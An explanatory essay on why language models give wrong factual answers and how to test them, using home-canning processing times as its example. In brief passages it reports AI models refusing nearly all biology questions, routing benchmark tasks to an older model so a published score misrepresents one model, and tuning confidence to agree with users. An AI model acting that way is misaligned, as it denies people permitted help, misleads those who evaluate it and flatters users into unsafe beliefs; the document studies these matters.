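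Post-training does not always help. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is post-training that uses people's ratings. In the models it studied, accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 percent, mostly because of the earlier step of imitating sample answers.

A high score on TruthfulQA today would also be weak evidence that a model is reliable about canning. The questions have been public for five years, and *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out that fixed tests like this one assume models have not already encountered them. Lin and colleagues warned that a good result does not imply truthfulness in a specialised subject. A developer can easily think to correct the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but is unlikely to think to correct an outdated processing time for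 a particular vegetable.

### Which pages count for more

The 60/40 example treats all pages equally, but some kinds of text influence a model more than others. For *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. They trained an existing model, LLaMA-2-7B, on both versions and checked which version of each fact it gave the higher probability. A model with no preference would favour each style 50 percent of the time.

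The model favoured newspaper style over social media style in 60.7 percent of cases, and over novel style in 63.9 percent. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5 percent. In another family of models, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, they added nine more biographies supporting the first group's version for every one supporting the second's. The model then favoured the first group's version for other people too, even though no biographies had been added for them. The same method reversed its preference for newspapers over novels.

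An earlier paper, *Taken out of context* (2023), reported a similar result. The training text contained two invented news sources' descriptions of fictional chatbots, along with examples of how some of the chatbots really behaved. The model learned to follow the source that had been right more often, even for chatbots without examples.

This could help official canning guidance, because extension service pages are formal, correctly spelled and probably consistent with most other text on most subjects, but a polished food blog would benefit for the same reasons. Agreement is also an imperfect sign of truth. When laboratory research leads an extension service to lengthen a processing time, the new page at first contradicts almost every older page on the subject. Both experiments further trained existing models on invented facts, so nobody has shown how strong these preferences are in practice.

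Similar conflicts arise when a search system retrieves contradictory pages. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. Five blog posts with the same wrong time might therefore outweigh one government table.

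The order of the pages can also matter. When the prompt contained contradictory answers, no model in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently chose the one from the trustworthy source. Llama models strongly favoured the first source, and GPT-4o often favoured the last. According to *Hidden Commitment* (2026), models may also choose one answer without mentioning the conflict. A home canner would then read "25 minutes" without knowing that another retrieved page gave 40.

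### Errors that clean text would not prevent

All these errors start with faulty text. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that clean text would not prevent every error in base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The proof compares writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is true.

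The proof divides all plausible statements into valid ones and errors. It then sets up a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can be used to classify them. A statement is classified as "valid" if the model gives it a probability greater than one divided by the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. The model's misclassification rate is the share of statements classified wrongly.

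Both kinds of misclassification lead to errors when the model writes:

- If a false statement counts as valid, the model has given it a probability above the threshold, so the model will sometimes write it.
- If a true statement counts as an error, the model has given it too little probability. A calibrated model must still write low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. True statements can make up only a small part of what it writes there, because there are relatively few of them and each has a low probability. Most of the rest will be false.

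Adding the two together gives the result:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test. The other two terms are usually small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the first term is about half a percent. The second, miscalibration, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make it small, since the model could otherwise reduce its average penalty by raising or lowering the probabilities of all those statements together.

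The error rate of a base model is therefore at least about twice its misclassification rate. If nothing in the corpus distinguishes the right birthdays from the wrong ones, the model can only guess on the test, and half of its judgements will be wrong. Almost every birthday it writes will also be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, to estimate how much a real corpus leaves out. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five birthdays in a large sample belongs to somebody mentioned nowhere else, then about one in five of the next birthdays to turn up will probably belong to somebody new. A calibrated model has to write about such people at roughly that rate, without any information about their birthdays. A base model trained on that sample can therefore be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays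 wrong.

The exact theorem subtracts some small terms, so with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18 percent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20 percent, so the minimum is not far below what is achievable.

These results assume error-free training data, so cleaning a corpus cannot by itself eliminate wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues expect realistic data to produce even more of them. They list "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause but don't analyse it formally because they consider the effect self-evident. Their theorems therefore don't predict how many extra mistakes a given amount of faulty text will cause. Experiments that deliberately add bad data can measure this.

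The theorems also have limits that matter for canning. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors on facts that appear more than once in its training data or that follow a rule, such as arithmetic. The tested time for green beans appears on many pages, so a wrong answer about it probably has another cause, such as conflicting times on other pages. The theorems apply better to a food that only one laboratory bulletin covers. They also don't make errors inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none of these mistakes, although it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

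### Facts that few pages state

Real models' error rates on rare facts are well above this theoretical minimum. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many documents in a corpus were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000.

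People given the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by training a smaller model, deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and training the model again from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It changed little on questions that had only a few, because the first model had also done badly on them.

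Their document counts are rough. When they checked 300 of the documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some of it. BLOOM is also an old model, but the pattern has lasted. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, an open model, through its training and found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia conclude that failures on rare and specialised knowledge persist, although larger models perform better on average.

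Collecting more web text is a weak remedy. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that five times as much data would usually bring only a small improvement. They also compared five corpora assembled by different groups and found that the same facts were common or rare in nearly all of them. Another large collection of web pages will probably add thousands about strawberry jam and very few about canning an unusual vegetable.

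Rare facts are also easier to corrupt. If the tested time for a food appears on three pages, four copies of one bad recipe would outnumber it. The same four copies would barely affect a fact that appears on 3,000 pages.

### Why wrong answers sound certain

In the 60/40 example, the model's probabilities contain considerable doubt, but the user sees none of it. Each of the 100 pages gives its time without qualification or any note that many other pages give a different one. The model learns to write sentences like the ones on those pages, so it writes "Process for 25 minutes", just as a recipe would.

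*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains that a model comes closest to storing a fact by recording which words tend to follow others. If the preceding words are not enough to bring out the right fact, the model still produces a fluent continuation. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to continue a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training text lacks such retractions. People who don't know a processing time usually don't publish a page about it, so the web contains far more answers than admissions of ignorance.

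A model's probabilities can still be informative. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so answers they give a 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. Post-training usually makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. After post-training, for example, GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7 to 74.0 percent, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). But a chart that Kalai and Vempala reproduce shows that its probabilities became a much poorer guide to whether its answers were right.

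The chat format may be part of the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites research showing that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user. RLHF can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user. Someone who writes "I boil my beans for 25 minutes, that's right, isn't it?" may therefore get a firmer yes than someone who asks a neutral question.

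The way developers test models adds to the problem. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who select and adjust models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting points for wrong answers.

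Different rewards during training can reduce the guessing. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a method that scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that a model does better by abstaining than by answering wrongly. Of the training methods in the study, it produced the most correct answers and the fewest false ones. The difference was especially clear on questions that almost no method could answer, where the TruthRL model made up very few answers while the other models made up many.

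Abstention works less well against errors that many sources share, because the model may assign the wrong answer a high probability. When Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Such disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it is missing when a shared error comes out the same each time. If 95 of the 100 canning pages gave the outdated time, a model that matched its corpus would give that time a probability of 95 percent, and an instruction to abstain below 90 percent would not stop it from answering.

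## Testing a model in one subject

To find out how often an assistant gives wrong canning advice, a developer has to ask it canning questions and have experts mark the answers. A good score on a general benchmark (a standard set of test questions, such as TruthfulQA) is a poor substitute for this test.

### Preparing the questions and answers

The questions should come from home canners, in their own words. Extension services receive such questions by phone and email, and an assistant already in use will have a log of them. Experts who make up questions tend to include the jar size and the altitude, whereas a user is more likely to type "how long green beans". A realistic test will also include many questions that wrongly assume an unsafe habit is safe, since unsafe habits were common in Anding's Texas survey.

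The developer then chooses one authoritative source of tested guidance, meaning instructions that laboratory or field work has validated. The National Center for Home Food Preservation's current tables would be suitable, and the developer should record the edition. If markers could consult any official-looking page, they would find support for several different processing times, some from before 1994. The chosen source may also contain mistakes, like the misprinted column heading on Penn State Extension's green bean page, so someone has to check its tables against each other before testing begins.

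One expert uses this source to write the correct answer to each question and the conditions it depends on. A colleague answers the same questions from the same source without seeing those answers. Where the two disagree, they go back to the source, and if that doesn't settle it, they drop the question. This check helps catch mistakes in the answer key, which would count against every model that got the question right.

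A random sample of users' questions may contain few of the cases that expose a bad model, so the experts should add some. These should include questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether longer boiling can replace a pressure canner, and questions with no safe answer, such as how long to process white peaches, for which any number of minutes is wrong.

The developer should report results for these extra questions separately. The experts picked them for their difficulty, as Lin and colleagues did for TruthfulQA, so mixing them with the random sample would overstate the error rate that ordinary users face. The developer should also keep the questions off the web so that the answers do not enter a future model's training data.

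### Marking the answers

An answer about canning usually makes several claims, some of which may be wrong. Markers therefore split the answer into atomic facts, single statements that they can check separately. Suppose a user at 3,000 feet with a weighted-gauge canner asks about green beans. The assistant replies that beans are low in acid and need a pressure canner. It says to process pints for 20 minutes and quarts for 25, at 10 pounds of pressure.

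| Atomic fact | Mark |
|---|---|
| Green beans are low in acid | Right |
| They need a pressure canner | Right |
| Pints take 20 minutes | Right |
| Quarts take 25 minutes | Right |
| The pressure should be 10 pounds | Wrong: 15 pounds at this altitude |

Four of the five facts are right, but a user who followed the answer would underheat every jar. An average of 80 percent hides this failure, so the whole answer should count as wrong. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule for long answers, counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, although they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. The separate marks are still worth keeping because they show the developer that this model has trouble with altitude rather than jar sizes.

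Abstentions need their own mark, and the markers have to decide whether each one was justified. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* describes a test in which a model answered questions about a patient's case from a written script and two people reviewed the answers. If the model declined to answer, they judged this appropriate when the script didn't contain the information. If it made something up, they judged whether the invention was medically reasonable. A canning test can use the same check for abstentions, but it shouldn't accept reasonable inventions, because an invented processing time can look reasonable and still be too short.

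Programs can do part of the splitting and checking, as in the benchmark HALoGEN. But Kalai and colleagues warn that a language model used for marking may occasionally accept a wrong answer that is a bluff. Experts should therefore re-mark a sample of the automatic results, including answers the program marked as right.

Finally, the markers weight each error by the harm it could do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that inventing a meaning for an acronym is less harmful than inventing a capacity limit for a lift. In canning, a processing time that is too short should be penalised far more heavily than one that is too long. The experts should set these weights before they see any answers, or they may be tempted to go easier on a model they like.

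### Scoring with a confidence target

Plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers, as some exams do, and stating the rule in the question. The model should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds a stated confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

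The formula comes from setting the average score for a guess to zero when the model's chance of being right is exactly *t*. If the chance is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 preprint of this work mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the version published in *Nature* in April 2026 has the correct figure.

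The choice of *t* can reverse the ranking of two models. In this invented example, each has answered the same 400 canning questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 260 |
| Wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Abstained | 40 | 130 |
| Plain accuracy | 75% | 65% |
| Score at *t* = 0.5 | 240 | 250 |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 | 120 | 230 |
| Score at *t* = 0.9 | −240 | 170 |
| Score at *t* = 0.99 | −5,640 | −730 |

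Model A has the higher plain accuracy. At *t* = 0.9, however, it loses 540 points for its 60 wrong answers and scores −240, while Model B loses only 90 points for its ten. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which is higher than Model A's total. A model scores above zero only when the share of its answers that are right, excluding abstentions, is greater than *t*. That share is 83 percent for Model A and 96 percent for Model B, so Model B scores above zero at *t* = 0.9 but below zero at *t* = 0.99.

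A developer can make the score account for harm by setting a higher *t* for questions where a mistake is dangerous. For a question about the texture of a jam, 0.5 may be reasonable. For one about low-acid vegetables, even 0.9 seems too lenient, because nine correct answers would offset one wrong answer that could cause botulism.

The ranking of real models can change in the same way. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that plain accuracy slightly favoured OpenAI's o4-mini over its newer GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini had a reason to guess if wrong answers carried no penalty, and it became the more accurate model as well.

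They then ran four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program kept the first answer; otherwise, it abstained.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Score at *t* = 0.5, rule stated | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
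| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it every time. When the instructions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every score. Stating the penalty also helped by itself. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the instructions mentioned it and would have scored 0.05 if they had not.

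The models still guessed far too often when wrong answers carried larger penalties. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Newer models may behave differently, which a developer can check in an afternoon by running the same canning questions at several values of *t*.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that users hardly ever state such a rule. A developer can put the target in the assistant's standing instructions, where it applies to every conversation, and should test the assistant with exactly those instructions. The three marks also don't fit a hedged answer such as "I think it's 25 minutes, but check the official table", which is neither a plain answer nor an abstention, so the markers need a rule for it. In canning, the safest rule is probably to mark only the number, because a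 hurried reader may skip the rest.

### How many questions are enough

A small test can't show that a model's error rate is very low, even if the model makes no mistakes. A model that gives wrong answers 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of answering 300 questions without an error. So if a model makes no errors in 300 answers, the test shows with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, when a test finds no errors, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of answers. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a developer would need about 3,000 answers with no mistakes.

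Model B made ten errors in 400 questions, a rate of 2.5 percent, but its true error rate could plausibly be between 1.2 and 4.6 percent. Smaller groups of questions leave more uncertainty. If only 20 of the 400 are about canning meat and the model gets them all right, it could still be wrong about meat 14 percent of the time. The most dangerous topics therefore need more questions than their share of user traffic would give them, and the results for each should be reported separately.

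These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Ten wordings of a question about green beans do not count as ten questions, because a model that has learned an outdated time will probably get them all wrong. The calculations also assume that the test questions resemble what users will ask later. Even a large number of questions about beans will not show how well the assistant answers questions about venison.

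When comparing two models, the developer should give both the same questions, so that neither gets an easier set, and look at the questions where their results differ. Kalai and colleagues compared models with a paired statistical test of this kind, using all 4,326 questions for every model.

### Measuring calibration

Kalai and colleagues explain calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, with the example of a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the average forecast chance of rain should equal the share of days on which it rains. In 1982, A. P. Dawid introduced a stricter standard that applies to each level of forecast separately. Under this standard, it should rain on about 10 percent of the days with a 10 percent forecast and about 80 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast.

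Expected calibration error reduces the stricter standard to one number. The tester groups a model's answers by confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the groups. Suppose a model gives 200 answers about canning a confidence of 95 percent and gets 160 of them right, and gives another 100 a confidence of 60 percent and gets 60 right. The gaps are 15 points and 0, so the expected calibration error is 10 points. The average doesn't show that all the overconfidence is in the 95 percent group. Users are most likely to follow those answers because they appear most certain, so the developer should look at that group by itself.

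Good calibration alone does not make a model's confidence useful. A forecaster in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days could forecast a 30 percent chance of rain every morning and meet even Dawid's standard, without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Similarly, if a model is right 75 percent of the time and always reports 75 percent confidence, users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

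Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), addresses this weakness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An assistant that should abstain when unsure needs a high AUROC, because otherwise it will withhold right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

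Both measures need a confidence figure for each answer, but many commercial chatbots don't provide their probabilities. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking "behavioral calibration" instead, by comparing right and wrong answers at several confidence targets to see whether the model abstains when it should. This also avoids the problem that one correct answer can be worded in many ways, each with a small probability.

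### Repeated questions and stubborn errors

A tester can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times. If the model samples answers in the 60/40 proportions of the earlier example, five attempts will produce conflicting answers about 91 percent of the time. Disagreement is a good reason to abstain. The tester must leave the usual random sampling switched on, or all five answers will be the same.

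But if 95 of the 100 pages give the outdated time, there is a 77 percent chance that all five attempts will produce it. Someone who takes agreement as a sign of reliability will then trust the wrong time more than before.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, use the term "stubborn" for such mistakes, which a model makes with high confidence and repeats across samples, unlike "transient" errors, which change from one attempt to the next. To study stubborn errors, the researchers had small open models answer each question five times and kept only the questions on which the five answers agreed in meaning. They then tried to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

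Methods that look for disagreement between sampled answers did poorly on part of this material. Semantic entropy, one of the best known, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. On questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia articles, its AUROC was 0.58 for Llama-2-7B and 0.59 for Llama-3-8B, not much better than chance. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it reached 0.71 for Llama-3-8B. The results are weak partly because Liew and colleagues had already removed the questions on which the answers disagreed. A consistency check would score better on an ordinary mix of questions, where it would catch the transient errors, but the stubborn errors would remain after a developer had added it.

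Their own method adds slight random noise to the numbers that represent the question and measures how sharply this changes the gradient, the direction in which training would next adjust the parameters. The theory is that the noise changes the gradient less when the model has learned a fact from many different contexts than when it has memorised a mistake. On the SQuAD questions, the method raised the AUROC to 0.74 and 0.78. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.77, barely ahead of the best alternative at 0.76. It requires access to a model's parameters, so a developer who rents a commercial model can't use it.

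Shared errors in training text may cause a model's persistent errors, because if most of the relevant pages contain the same mistake, the model will give that mistake most of the probability. Liew and colleagues instead suggest that the model has memorised sparse or noisy patterns. Their main experiments test neither explanation, because they measure the models' answers and gradients without tracing the errors to training text.

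The difference matters for canning because the noise test might pass a wrong processing time that hundreds of blogs have copied from one old handbook. That time appears in many contexts, as a well-supported fact would under the theory. The test might also reject a correct time that only one laboratory bulletin gives. Liew and colleagues warn that their method may flag rare facts as errors. They consider this caution acceptable where the stakes are high, but it would hide some of the tested guidance that a home canner can't easily find elsewhere.

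Rewording the question is a cheaper test. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put each question in 30 different ways, without adding hints, and also varied the instructions and the sampling settings. They then sorted the questions that a model had first answered wrongly into three groups:

- At least one version of the question got a correct answer.
- No version got a correct answer, but the model expressed uncertainty at least once.
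- Every version got a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

About ten rewordings produced nearly the same groups as all 30. Kim and colleagues re-examined 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The correction methods worked much better on questions that some rewording could fix. The detection methods flagged openly expressed doubt, which users can already see, more readily than confident errors.

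A correct answer to one rewording is weak evidence that a model has learned the fact. When a model got a question wrong but answered at least one rewording correctly, it typically answered only a small share of the rewordings correctly, about 17 percent for a Gemma model and 13 percent for a Llama model. Canning times are mostly round numbers, so a model could guess the right one in ten attempts. A developer should record how many of the ten answers were right and count one right answer out of ten as a failure, because the user will ask only once.

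Some models may contain a trace of the right answer even when their output is consistently wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained small classifiers on models' internal activity to predict whether an answer was correct. On trivia questions put to Mistral-7b-Instruct, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the average of the model's own output scores. But classifiers trained on one type of task did not generalise to tasks that needed different skills. To use one for canning, a developer would probably need canning answers that experts had already marked, which a marked test set provides.

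### Results for current models

The most recent broad comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall and abstention. Scores range from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount and abstentions don't change it, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These results don't include models released later that month.

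A year earlier, when the benchmark first appeared, the leading models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Progress since then is probably greater than the difference between the two figures, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original.

The ranking depends on the measure, as it did with the 400 canning questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. If 9 points were deducted for each wrong answer, Gemini would score between 15 and 20 per 100 questions, and Claude about −130. That calculation is a little unfair to Claude, which wasn't told about such a penalty and might have abstained more if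 it had been. Still, a canning assistant built on Claude might give four times as many wrong answers as one built on Gemini, which had the highest net score.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. This means that when the model did not produce the right answer, it nearly always abstained or gave a partial answer, not that 4 percent of all its answers were wrong. A model with very little knowledge could achieve the same rate by abstaining on almost every question.

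The scores may also combine answers from more than one model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, sent about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' general index, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the published score covered both models' answers. Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions. A question about botulinum toxin might conceivably trigger the same safeguard, so a canning test should record which model produced each answer.

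AA-Omniscience's six fields are business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a group that combines science, engineering and mathematics. None of them is cooking. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions were almost the same as on the private ones, so there is little sign that models had gained by training on the public questions.

Other benchmarks come closer to canning in some respects. SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA by researchers at Google, corrects faults in the original but still uses short questions with one fixed answer, so it cannot test whether a model would ask for the altitude. Google's FACTS suite adds questions about images, questions that require a web search, and questions to be answered from a supplied document. The last kind resembles the task of an assistant with retrieval, although a model can pass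 by accurately repeating an outdated document.

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best template for a canning test. It has 5,000 health conversations, which graders mark against criteria written by physicians. Food preservation specialists could write similar criteria for canning, such as "asks for the altitude" or "does not give a boiling time for low-acid food". They should make the most dangerous errors an automatic failure, so that points for a clear explanation cannot offset a wrong processing time.

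### Testing recipes

Researchers often judge a machine-written recipe by comparing its text with a human-written one for the same dish. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore uses another model's representations of words to compare their meanings. All of these measures give a single wrong number very little weight. If a 200-word human-written recipe calls for 25 minutes and the machine-written one is identical except that it calls for 20, the two share 99.5 percent of their words.

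A test can also give a good answer a low score. Vij, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation*, point out that a high-quality recipe can score badly because it shares little text with the reference recipe. Two good cooks, for example, may describe the same stew in quite different words.

More specific measures check the parts of a recipe that matter most. *Losses that Cook* (Ottoborgo, Rege Cambrin and Garza, 2026) tested models on pasta, rice and sandwich recipes. Its quantity precision score measures how accurate the amounts are for the ingredients the model correctly included. Time precision and temperature precision measure the accuracy of the durations and temperatures in the instructions. The table compares four of the paper's models, with each measure out of 100.

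| Model | BERTScore | Quantity precision | Time precision | Temperature precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no recipe training | 85.7 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, no recipe training | 87.9 | 25.1 | 41.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary recipe training | 88.8 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, training that stresses ingredients and numbers | 91.0 | 65.1 | 62.0 | 67.9 |

The larger model had the best temperature precision in the study but the lowest BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. Anyone choosing by text similarity would have preferred the untrained small model over it, even though the small model got temperatures right less than half as often. Similarity and precision did rise together across the three versions of the small model, so text similarity has some value, but it is too coarse to show which numbers are wrong.

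Precision against a reference has a weakness in ordinary cooking. A casserole may turn out well at several temperatures, so an answer that differs from the reference may still be sound. The measure suits canning better, because a home canner has to follow the tested time for a given food, jar and altitude exactly, and the reference is the tested process itself. Ottoborgo and colleagues warn that unusual wording or formatting may also cause errors in the program that extracts the numbers, so someone should check a sample by hand.

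Vij and colleagues used a looser test, which checks whether times and temperatures are present and fall within a sensible range for the cooking method. After recipe training, one small model scored 0.97 out of 1 for the detail of its steps but only 0.03 for its times and temperatures, a fault that a reader might overlook. A range check would catch a cake that bakes for 40 hours but not quarts of green beans processed for 20 minutes, because that is a normal time for pints.

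Expert readers provide a better test still, though they too are judging text. In a study by Ottoborgo and colleagues, three annotators compared 64 pairs of recipes. They preferred the specially trained model's recipe in 62 percent of comparisons and the ordinarily trained model's in 11 percent. The annotators could notice a missing ingredient or steps in the wrong order, but they could not tell whether the sauce would split.

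For most dishes, the better test is to have several cooks who do not know where the recipe came from follow it exactly and note every point where they had to guess or were tempted to correct something. The burger trial was not a test of this kind, because a chef wrote the instructions.

A new canning recipe needs the laboratory test with temperature probes, because cooking and tasting it are not enough. Few developers can afford to run that test for every answer, so an assistant should repeat processes that a laboratory has already tested. Its developer should mark any processing time the assistant makes up as wrong, however plausible it looks.

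## Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

When a test shows that an assistant gives too short a canning time, the developer has to find out why, because the fix depends on the cause. If the assistant repeated a false page, correcting or removing that page may be enough. If the right time appears on too few pages for the model to have learned it, the developer has to supply it from a tested table. If the assistant already had that table and read the wrong row, supplying it again won't help.

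### Where false statements come from

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) sorted language models' errors by looking for their origins in training text. They first gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, such as writing code, citing research papers and summarising news stories. Automatic checkers then split about 150,000 responses into individual claims and compared each claim with a trusted source. Between 4 and 86 percent of GPT-4's claims were wrong, depending on the task. The models tested, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now outdated, so their error rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

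For a sample of the false statements, the researchers searched large collections of web text and distinguished three types of error:

- The correct fact was in the corpus, but the model still got it wrong.
- The corpus contained the false statement, or a true statement that misleads out of context.
- The corpus contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

A wrong answer can fit more than one description of its cause. A corpus may include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that claim he was born in Kenya. This overlap is probably normal in canning, because the web has both tested and outdated processing times for the same food.

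The clearest traces came from programming, where the models sometimes loaded packages (ready-made code that a program loads by name) that do not exist in the official Python index. Many of the invented names appeared in the text the researchers searched.

| Model | Corpus searched | Invented packages found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
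| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

These counts are so small that the true share for Llama-3-70B, which had 21 matches out of 29, could plausibly be from 53 to 87 percent. More seriously, only OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had published its training corpus. For the other models, the researchers searched public collections of web pages as stand-ins, and whether a name appears in C4 does not establish whether it was in Llama's training data. OLMo's 38 percent is the only figure based on a model's actual training corpus, and it is the lowest in the table.

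Most of the matching pages were probably not wrong, either. When Ravichander and colleagues read some of them, they found names that belonged to a programmer's private project, to a function inside another package, or to code in a different language. Some invented names, such as "your_module", are plainly placeholders for the reader to replace. The models had taken text that was correct in its original context and misapplied it, as someone might mistake the advice to boil canned beans before eating them for a canning instruction. A filter that removed only false pages would have kept nearly all of this text.

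Errors about US senators arose differently. The prompts asked whether any senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The right answer was always no, but the models often named a senator and gave them the wrong college. When the Llama models made this mistake, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article that gave the senator's actual college. Correct text in C4 was therefore not enough to prevent the mistake, although the wording of the question may have encouraged it.

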